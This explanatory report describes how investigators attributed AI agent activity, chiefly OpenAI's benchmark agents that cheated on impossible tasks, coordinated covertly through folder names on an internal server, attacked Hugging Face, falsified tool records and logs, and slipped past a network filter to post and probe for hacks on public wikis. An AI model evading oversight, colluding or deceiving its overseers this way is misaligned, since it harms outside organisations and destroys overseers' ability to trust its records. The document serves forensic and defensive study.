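In its February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies were collecting Claude's answers for distillation (training one model on another's output).

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach. The prompts could also look ordinary, such as Anthropic's example of one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern appeared only when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

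| Company | Exchanges | Reported signals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

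(Request metadata is the technical information that accompanies a request.)

Some of these signals link accounts to each other, and others suggest who is behind them. A shared payment card can show that two accounts have a common operator without revealing who it is. Metadata that leads to a known employee can identify a company, but may cover only a few of the accounts. Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts of different types, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

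MiniMax's accounts also reacted to events together. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a group of accounts already shares a narrow set of prompts, a sudden change across the group is further evidence of a common operator. A single account switching to a new model is not evidence of this, since many customers do the same.

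Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions and that other companies had corroborated some of them. Its post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the matches were. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly by publication.

Anthropic says the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large pools of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Correctly linking all of these accounts to the service would therefore not justify attributing all their activity to one AI company.

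### When the account belongs to someone else

Sign-up checks identify the person who passed them, who may not be the one using the account now. An overseer should therefore find out how the current user got the account before assuming that they are the person it is registered to.

| Type of account | Whom the records name | What may give it away | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Possibly nobody real | Sign-up details or early behaviour shared with other new accounts | Limit its use and look for related accounts |
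| Stolen | The victim | A sudden change in location, subject or volume, often while normal use continues | Revoke the stolen key and warn the owner |
| Borrowed or rented | Someone who agreed to lend it | A similar change, but no complaint from the owner | Restrict it and ask the owner who was using it |
| Resold | A middleman | Many unrelated subjects, languages and working hours | Group the requests before attributing any of them |

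None of these signs is conclusive. An employee who travels can look like a thief, and a company that builds an app on a model can look like a reseller, because both companies send requests from thousands of unrelated people through one account. A legitimate company can give each user a stable code and include it with every request that user makes, so that the model company can tell users apart without learning their names. A proxy service that breaks the rules has no reason to do this and could invent the codes.

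Services tend to trust an account more as it ages. This is a sensible defense against floods of new accounts, but it also makes old accounts more valuable to steal. If an overseer suspects a theft, it should treat the records from before and after the suspected date as two separate accounts. Otherwise, the owner's years of innocent use can make the thief's requests look normal, or the owner can come under suspicion for them.

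When a key is stolen, even a date may not be enough to separate the owner's actions from the thief's, because both can use the key during the same hour. The overseer then has to separate individual sessions, using fields such as the network address, the harness and the files involved. In the clinic example, even a perfect identity check on the freight firm would not have separated its invoices from the stolen patient files.

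## Reconstructing an incident from internal logs

An organisation that runs the agents itself can start from transcripts rather than accounts, and transcripts identify each instance directly. Linking the transcripts can still take a lot of work, as it did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to capture a secret string called a flag. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended flaw is useless in 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages,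 by writing them as folder names. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. About 95 percent were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. The next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

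OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert on June 27 led its staff to an earlier message board on the same server, but they advised that the test could continue. The alert that started the full investigation came on July 19. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. This match alone was not conclusive, because agents had found some of their credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account, which were rare enough to show that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

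OpenAI then invited outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August.

### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The investigators started with OpenAI's July 20 copy of the message board. The relevant part of the server held about 20 million entries. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order and would show these first. Searching for "zz" narrowed the entries to 1.2 million. Most of these were pieces of files, which had been split up because a folder name holds little text. Once reassembled, the entries made up about 6,000 files and about 63,000 separate messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries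 and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

Many messages named their author, but the agents chose their own names and the board did not check them. On July 13 one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an action that neither wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 19 agents had published keys, and they had signed 429 messages.

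To identify the other authors, the investigators needed the agents' transcripts, which contain each agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. For a given message, tracing works like this:

1. Search the transcripts for the tool call that created the message.
2. Read the reasoning around that call to find out why the agent wrote it.
3. Search the other transcripts for agents that read the message and reacted to it.

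The result resembles a provenance graph, and it connects agents that shared no trace identifier.

The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a phase of some large project, until tracing on their last visit showed that it was a name. An agent called PHASEONE10841 had founded the board. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took a similar name, received the first agent's notes and began assigning work. METR estimates that while this second agent was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the second agent, sometimes through other agents.

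### Choosing which transcripts to read

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. They could not tell how much this selection left out. For their third visit, OpenAI instead searched the ExploitGym transcripts for the address of the message board. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

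The first search found agents that had left known traces of the attack. The second found agents that had been in contact with the others, regardless of what they were doing, and gave a much fuller picture.

To measure the gap, the investigators had sampled 100 messages at random during their second visit. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three to an author in the first set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. Even a perfect search would leave wide uncertainty with so few messages, because three out of 15 is compatible with anything from about 7 to 45 percent. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for some that it failed to trace, the first set held roughly 30 percent of the messages about the attack. Its share of all board activity could be different.

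The missing transcripts changed the account of what happened as well as the numbers. In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt wrote that the team learned only on the third visit about the second PHASEONE agent, the falsified records and the broad division of work.

### Testing for completeness

The investigators repeated the test on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, leaving out pieces of files, and had AI agents search for the exact action that produced each one. The agents found the action for 93 messages, only the likely author for six, and no author for one.

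Most of the six fell into gaps in the records. Some transcripts ended before the agent had stopped posting. In other cases, the container in which the agent ran had reset, which erased recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's own memory. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it could see messages it had written but did not remember sending. (METR's breakdown of the reasons adds up to seven, so it may count one message twice.)

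If the search can find the writing action for 93 of 100 sampled messages, the true share for the whole board is probably between about 86 and 97 percent. The share for which it can find at least the author is probably between about 95 and nearly 100 percent. METR concludes that the set contains a bit over 90 percent of board activity and that the agents in it produced "well over 95%". Both are reasonable best estimates, but the sample alone doesn't rule out slightly lower figures. A separate calculation, which put the activity lost to resets at 3 to 4 percent, fits the first conclusion.

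The test could still miss several things:

- **Silent readers.** An agent that read the board and acted on it without posting has no message to sample. The search for the board's address should have found its transcript, but the test can't confirm this.
- **Other channels.** Agents also communicated elsewhere on Artifactory, on outside services and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory, and the investigators did not check this figure carefully.
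- **Deleted messages.** The test samples only what remained on July 20.
- **Important agents that wrote little.** An agent that wrote ten of the 63,000 messages would have only a 1.6 percent chance of appearing in the sample, even if one of the ten contained the stolen credentials.
- **Wrong matches.** If the search attributed a message to the wrong action, the test would count it as a success.

Both sets of records came from OpenAI, but the test still offers some protection against selective disclosure. If OpenAI had withheld the transcript of a busy agent, that agent's messages on the board would have had no matching transcript. To hide the agent completely, OpenAI would also have had to remove its messages and other agents' replies to them.

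### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover them within the time and computing power available. The investigators worked out the action times from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date or receiving a fresh reply from a website. Many of these moments were available only because the agents had gained unauthorized internet access.

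The method spaces entries evenly between two known times. Suppose an agent's transcript shows 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 240. The method places entry 220, which is halfway between them, at 14:05. If the agent spent the first nine of those ten minutes waiting for one slow command, entry 220 happened at about 14:09:30, and the estimate is four and a half minutes early.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy. METR warns that times in sparse stretches, or near the start or end of a transcript,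 may be wrong by hours. In a smaller check, OpenAI retrieved the true times of ten estimated actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes.

An investigator who wants to know which agent led and which followed needs the order of events. Messages can sometimes show that order without timestamps. If a transcript shows an agent reading a message and then changing its target, the message's author must have written it before both events, even if the estimated times are wrong by hours.

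Times matter more when no message connects two events. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified a tool record before the agent whose method became popular did. If so, the later agent spread the idea but was not the first to have it. However, METR notes that errors in its times could explain this apparent order.

Even a correct order of events doesn't prove that one agent influenced another. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board at 21:13 on July 9, and another did so about five hours later. METR believes the second agent had the idea independently, because in its reasoning it described the mailbox as a new convention it was thinking of introducing. Later, an agent inspected a mailbox seven minutes after its creation and reasoned that it would adopt the same convention, which is good evidence of copying.

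An agent can also be wrong about its own influence. PHASEONE10841 apparently thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own first message had prompted others to join.

### Sorting the activity with AI analysts

The investigators first used simple text patterns to sort messages by form. Of the non-file messages that fit a category, just over half shared information or ideas and about a quarter were questions or requests. But the investigators could not tell from these patterns whether an agent took part in the attack, and many transcripts contained millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

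They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript 12 times, looking for a different behaviour each time. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps, so it depends on the model's judgement of what counts as taking part. Another sweep looked for agents that considered warning a human. It returned ten results, but METR judged only three to six of them to be real, and none of those agents warned anyone.

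The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied, and produced well over a thousand pages of reports. Greenblatt half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

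The errors could also favour the agents under investigation. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, the analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

This is a particular worry because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They checked the most important claims by hand and asked the analysts to set out their evidence so that a person could follow it. Using another company's model for some of the analysis would have been a further safeguard, since that model would be less likely to share the same bias.

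The traced messages are probably the most reliable part of the findings, because anyone with the data can compare a message with the tool call that wrote it. The counts of motives are less reliable. An analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and reported that 97 showed interest in the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

### Falsified records

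At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain falsified tool records, which show a command that did not run or a result that the command did not produce. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had captured the flag in the intended way, and they wanted to deceive it. OpenAI used no such scorer. All the falsified records the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

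The true number is probably higher. An earlier sweep for deception missed all of the falsified records, and the later sweep that found the 96 transcripts missed several others, including one from PHASEONE10841. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, but METR argues that if it had occurred, METR would also expect to see some cases of intermediate skill, and it saw none.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files inside their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them separately. Keeping the log out of an agent's reach therefore protected it from later changes. It did not help when the agent interfered with the tool system, because even a tamper-evident log will preserve a record that was already false when it arrived.

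An operator can protect against this by recording the same action in two places, at least one of which the agent cannot influence. The message board served this purpose by accident. An agent might make its transcript show a harmless command in place of one that posted a message, but the message would still appear on the board. Of the 100 messages in the completeness test, only one had no identifiable author, and one more had a likely author but an unexplained gap, so agents probably did not hide many posts this way. The test doesn't cover actions that left nothing on the board. To check those, an investigator would need network records or the target's own logs.

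The agents' reasoning was another check. The agents showed little interest in disguising it, even while they worked on falsifying their tool calls, and the transcripts showed their preparations. Greenblatt cautions that future models may do most of their reasoning internally instead of in readable text, which would remove this check.

The investigators also looked for changes to the message board. They saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw no attempt succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the system running Artifactory by July 19, the day before OpenAI made its copy, so later changes remain possible.

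### Limits on scope and access

Critics objected to the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, which ended on July 13, but agents broke into more of its infrastructure on July 19. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the investigators depended on it for data, computing credits and any future invitation. Some critics concluded that such an investigation should not be called independent.

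METR discloses most of these limits in the report. It took no payment, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also says it considered whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings. OpenAI said it chose July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they reported that their data was incomplete, and the second return visit produced many of the main findings.

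These replies address the charge of concealment better than the charge of narrow scope. Even good evidence about July 7 to 13 cannot show what the agents did the following week or whether they used the same board to attack anyone else.

The investigators also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not replay sessions to test whether a particular message made an agent join. The transcripts show what agents read and how they explained their choices, but not what they would have done without that message.

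### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the same attack without access to the message board or the transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described a single "autonomous agent framework" working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

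Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between July 9 and July 13. By July 27 Hugging Face knew that the attack had come from OpenAI, but it still wrote about one attacker. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the opening, which attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, also describes what "the agent" did.

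The 6,280 clusters are groups of related actions, not agents. Hugging Face's records did not reliably show how many instances were involved, because the agents shared almost everything a victim can observe. They worked through the same outside machine, which they had broken into. They reused stolen credentials that other agents had posted on the board. They also put commands in a shared dataset, and the compromised servers retrieved them with no information about which agent had written them.

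The next table uses three invented actions to show the difference.

| Action | OpenAI's records | Hugging Face's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a stolen key | Agent 1, which then posts the key on the board | Outside machine, key K |
| Uses the key to read a file | Agent 2, after reading agent 1's message | Outside machine, key K |
| Uses the key to copy a dataset | Agent 3, on agent 2's instructions | Outside machine, key K |

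Counting simultaneous actions would not have solved the problem. One agent can run several commands at once, and several agents can take turns.

Hugging Face had an unusually good source in the agents' own logs, some of which it recovered from the outside machine while stopping the attack. Matching these with its own logs gave it a detailed sequence of commands, including some from before the agents reached its servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions on July 11, about 44 percent of the whole. Messages on the board also peaked that day, so two largely separate sets of records indicate that the attack was most intense then.

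Treating hundreds of agents as one did little harm to the defence, since revoking the credentials and closing the shared machine stopped them all. But it may be part of why Hugging Face's view of the motive differed from METR's findings. Hugging Face reasonably inferred from the five datasets opened that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. In METR's sample of 100 agents, about 60 percent mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The stolen files fit either motive, and the agents' reasoning, which could distinguish them, was in OpenAI's records.

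## Attributing agents from outside the company that runs them

Hugging Face could search its own servers, but most people who find an agent's traces have only what it left in public, such as posts, edit histories and sometimes a visitor log. In September 2026, a small group of researchers used such traces to attribute thousands of posts on an old German website to OpenAI. The posts came from the wiki agents whose work resembled the RubyGems packages.

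Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a wiki for German-speaking developers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counted about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks. The number of names doesn't show how many agents there were, because the agents chose their own names and one agent could use several.

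The agents worked on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then very little time for each remaining question. An agent that had already seen the later questions could save others time by posting the answers.

The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how they got around this. Browsers normally use GET requests to fetch pages, and OpenAI's filter seems to have treated these requests as read-only. DseWiki's software, which is more than 20 years old, also accepts edits as GET requests.

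Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki by looking where an agent might look. They asked Kimi K3, one of Moonshot AI's models, what kinds of software would let someone write with GET requests, and it suggested early wikis. When they asked for names, the second wiki it listed was UseModWiki, the software family that DseWiki seems to belong to. Agents from two companies could end up on the same wiki independently in the same way, so two sets of posts in one place are weak evidence of a common operator.

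### What each signal is worth

About half the names suggested a connection with OpenAI, according to tbreak. Such names would be easy to forge, but a hoax seems unlikely because the hoaxer would have had to keep it up for weeks on a site that almost nobody read. A more plausible alternative is that the agents belonged to one of OpenAI's customers, since an agent running on an OpenAI model might well call itself an OpenAI agent, whoever was paying for it.

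Of about 17,000 edits in the wiki's logs, 98.5 percent came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. A web visitor's address is hard to fake, because the website sends its reply there. The addresses are good evidence of automation, since hobbyists rarely edit a wiki from a data centre, but much weaker evidence of which Azure customer was responsible, since anyone can rent a machine from Azure. Suppose a quarter of all other large agent operators also used Azure. The addresses would then make OpenAI only about four times more likely than one of the others, a match weight of 2. Having 17,000 edits instead of 100 hardly changes this, because one operator's agents would normally all use the same cloud service.

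The logs also recorded page fetches by an OpenAI tool. According to OpenAI's documentation, one such tool, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question and doesn't crawl the web automatically. A genuine ChatGPT-User fetch could therefore come from any ChatGPT user, including a moderator who pasted in a link to ask what was going on.

A fetch may also be fake. *ChatGPT-User*, a page by the bot-detection company Centinel Analytica, points out that anyone can send the tool's name with a request. It treats a cryptographic signature, or an address on OpenAI's published list, as proof that the request is genuine. Willison found that requests from ChatGPT's agent carry a signature that any website can check against a public key. A listed address is stronger evidence that a request is genuine than an unlisted address is that it's fake. In *Whitelisted OpenAI IPs from chatgpt_connectors.json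 but seeing calls from other IPs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported calls from Microsoft addresses that were not on the list for one OpenAI service, and a reply said that this was expected.

Visits from OpenAI itself are more informative. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's visitor log on June 21. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on June 22. On June 26, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki.

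The timing could be a coincidence if the agents' tasks happened to end that day. If they were equally likely to end on any day in a month, the chance of them ending the day after the first visit is 1 in 30. However, a stop on the same day or two days later would have looked just as suspicious, so 1 in 10 is a fairer figure. A coincidence also wouldn't explain the visits, because few people at OpenAI would otherwise have a reason to read a nearly abandoned German wiki. On the other hand, OpenAI might have done the same if it had caught a customer's agents and suspended the account. The agents also returned briefly on July 1 and 2, which suggests that whatever happened on June 22 didn't stop all of them.

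Some of the posts help with attribution because they describe the environment the agents were working in. One explained how to disguise a forbidden request as traffic to Azure's storage service. Willison infers from this that the agents' web traffic went through a gateway that allowed only GET requests, except to a short list of approved addresses. On June 20, an agent posted a trick for getting past the network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. If both posts were accurate, the two agents were probably behind the same kind of gateway, which suggests a single operator. An outsider can't tell whose gateway it was, but OpenAI could compare the description with its own settings.

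Von Arx and colleagues concluded that the agents appeared to be internal OpenAI agents. The team could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing, and had none of the agents' private reasoning.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" in a post on X after Reuters reported the findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role and said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such behaviour.

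This is much stronger evidence than any of the public signals. OpenAI has the transcripts, and it had little reason to accept blame for somebody else's agents. If a customer had been responsible, OpenAI would probably have said so.

OpenAI's confirmation was also narrow. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited. So the researchers' belief that OpenAI shut the agents down on June 22 still depended on the timing. On September 10, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the German wiki was the only one of these sites OpenAI had acknowledged.

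OpenAI's earlier silence did not mean that nothing had happened. Its report on the Hugging Face attack, published on August 26, did not explicitly mention the wiki, although people at the company had visited it in June. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment (unintended behaviour by a model) that it had already described in its research, but had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. Anonymous sources told Reuters, as quoted by Willison, that officials had known for weeks and that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

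### Was this the swarm that attacked Hugging Face?

Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki agents were probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The main reason, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, is that the wiki agents had permission to use the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had to break out of a closed test environment. The wiki agents were also looking up statistics, whereas the attackers were trying to exploit software flaws. Nearly all the wiki activity had ended more than two weeks before the attack began.

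This is good evidence that the two groups came from different test or training runs, but it doesn't rule out contact between them. Agents using OpenAI's internal package server, where the Hugging Face attackers later had their message board, first gained internet access on May 26. For almost four weeks, some of them could have read DseWiki or posted there under any name. OpenAI could check this by searching those agents' transcripts for the wiki's address, as it later did with the address of the internal message board. Both groups may also have run on the same model, but outsiders could not determine this from the posts.

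The same company is responsible whether there was one swarm or two. But the number affects what the company needs to fix, because the wiki agents exploited a filter that was too permissive with GET requests, while the others found a way out through a package server.

### Searching for more sites

Within hours of the report's release, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more sites, which he had found by giving the published data to his own AI agent and telling it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Axios reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, had soon found likely traces on at least 14 websites.

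Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six sets of investigators for their Reuters article, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many of the investigators had looked for strings identical to those on the German wiki, the same or similar usernames, or attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

Finding the same long string in two sets of posts made at about the same time is strong evidence that the sets are connected, because unrelated agents would hardly ever produce it. A matching username is weaker evidence if it consists of obvious parts, such as a task's name and a number. A shared question is weaker still, because two AI companies might buy test questions from the same supplier, and their agents would then look up the same cancer statistics, for example, without any contact.

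Matches from May to July are much more convincing than those from September 4 onward, when anyone could download the agents' names and phrases and post them as a joke. This applies only if the website's server recorded the date and the person posting couldn't choose it.

The agents left some of the traces simply by reading web pages. The software developer Kenneth DeGraff linked some of the activity to a link shortener at Vanderbilt University that publishes its own visitor statistics. According to Nolan, agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and their queries about FBI crime data ended up in the public log, along with someone else's access key. The agents had been searching the web for exposed keys and used them to get public crime figures without passing the site's anti-bot checks.

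The investigators' counts differed:

| Who counted | Further sites |
|---|---|
| All the investigators Reuters spoke to | More than 10 |
| Researchers cited by Nolan | At least 12 |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit | 18 |
| Von Arx's group | 23 |

Reuters could not verify every site. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. Helmut Leitner hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, and these could reasonably count as one site or six. The investigators may also have required different amounts of evidence, and many finds were only a handful of posts. Von Arx warned that all the totals were incomplete.

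Connecting a site to the wiki swarm is easier than connecting it directly to a company. Some investigators traced activity to Azure addresses, but Axios reports that nobody had tied most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI's confirmation helps attribute a site that closely matches the German wiki, because the wiki's operator is known. It helps less with a site that is linked to the wiki only through other sites. If there is a 90 percent chance that a second site belongs with the wiki, and a 90 percent chance that a third belongs with the second, the chance that both links are right is only 81 percent.

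OpenAI did not directly answer Reuters' question about the number of sites. Soon after the story appeared, the University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on several investigators' lists, said OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity on our site". Satter and Seetharaman reported in an update that Leitner had received an unsigned email a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. OpenAI's contact with Toronto supports the investigators' work, but a reference to "possible" activity does not confirm it.

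### The urlquery.net study

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI research organisation Transluce on September 23, describes a larger search that found attempts at hacking. The search covered about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. urlquery.net is a security service that visits a web address on request and reports what it finds. An agent that can't reach a page directly can submit the page's address to the service, and the public report preserves that address.

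Three groups of scans contained attempts to break into providers of public data. The agents seem to have tried to look up statistics and turned to hacking when ordinary methods failed.

| Dates in 2026 | Target | Linked to the wiki swarm? |
|---|---|---|
| May 25–26 | University of New Mexico's digital library | No |
| May 28 | Data USA, a site for US public statistics | Yes |
| June 20–21 | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Yes |

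Cable and colleagues based the two links on shared targets, tactics and timing. The shared target is easy to check for Data USA, because agents on DseWiki had created pages with names such as "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". A shared target alone would not establish the link, since Data USA is a public site that any company's agents might use.

The tactics are more distinctive. Agents put small programs in the web addresses they submitted so that the scanning service would run the programs. They used this technique in thousands of requests from mid-April, and in many of these they sought data from the same sources as the wiki agents.

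The best evidence of a common operator is probably that this activity collapsed on the same day as the activity on DseWiki. Agents from two unrelated companies could have the same idea or need the same statistics, but they would be unlikely to stop on the same day. One operator switching them all off explains the timing better.

The New Mexico attempt came only two days before the one on Data USA and went through the same service, urlquery.net, but Cable and colleagues did not attribute it to the known swarm. This was sensible, because anyone can use the service, and human hackers also commonly use the tactics they found, such as sending database commands through a web address.

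Cable and colleagues also graded their evidence by date. The packed programs go back to March 6, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the page directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally submitted a program. They are less confident about bursts of scans from November 2025, which sought theme-park and Thai government statistics by simpler methods and could have come from a person with a script. The whole series is consistent with agents learning these tricks during training, but they say it doesn't prove this.

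Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded, although they could not see private scans or attacks that went through other services. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers think these infiltrations probably include the incident they found. If so, that would support one of their two links and suggest that the public scans showed only part of what happened.

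### A procedure for outsiders

An outsider should save the evidence before trying to explain it. DseWiki's moderator was already deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order in June, and agents responded by making backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ". Von Arx and colleagues rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the edit history, but a few are lost because the wiki doesn't keep very short edits. A reader of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on the forum LessWrong urged others to record such evidence before agents or site administrators removed it.

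The saved copy should include edit histories and server times, and its hash should go to someone independent. Any published version should leave out personal details and working access keys. Studying a copy is also better than returning to the site, because DseWiki publishes its visitors' addresses and every curious reader adds to the log that investigators are using. A visit from OpenAI after September 4 could mean only that someone there had read the news.

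Site owners may have server logs that nobody else can see, so it is worth contacting them before those logs expire. An owner can sometimes do the whole investigation. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself and attributed the agents to OpenAI.

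The next task is to list the rival explanations and assess how well each fits every signal. For DseWiki, the main explanations are OpenAI's own agents, a customer's agents running on an OpenAI model, and an impostor.

| Signal | OpenAI's own agents | A customer's agents | An impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that mention OpenAI | Likely | Likely | Almost certain |
| Azure addresses | Likely | Possible | Possible |
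| Fetches by OpenAI's tool | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Posts about a timed task behind a filter | Likely | Possible | Possible, but a lot of work to invent |
| OpenAI visits just before the stop | Likely | Possible, if OpenAI suspended the customer | Unlikely |

A signal helps distinguish between the explanations only where the entries in its row differ. The fetches fit all three explanations equally well, so they should not affect the conclusion. The visits are strong evidence against an impostor, but no public signal clearly rules out a customer.

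Each claim needs its own level of confidence. Before OpenAI's statement, an outsider could be almost certain that AI agents had written the posts and fairly confident that most of them had a single operator. It was likely, but less certain, that OpenAI was the operator. The claim that OpenAI had deliberately stopped the agents was weaker still, because it depended on the other three claims and on the timing.

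Finally, the outsider should ask the company for a check that only it can make. The request could give the company some unusual strings from a site that the investigators have not yet made public, without naming the site, and ask where and when its agents posted them. If a search engine can't find the strings and the company gives the right site and times, it must have found the posts in its own records. This is better than asking whether the agents were the company's, because nobody else can test a yes or no answer to that question. If the company reports no match, the result is harder to interpret, because its search may have missed the posts. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation missed most of the messages about the attack, so the outsider should also ask which records the company searched, and how.

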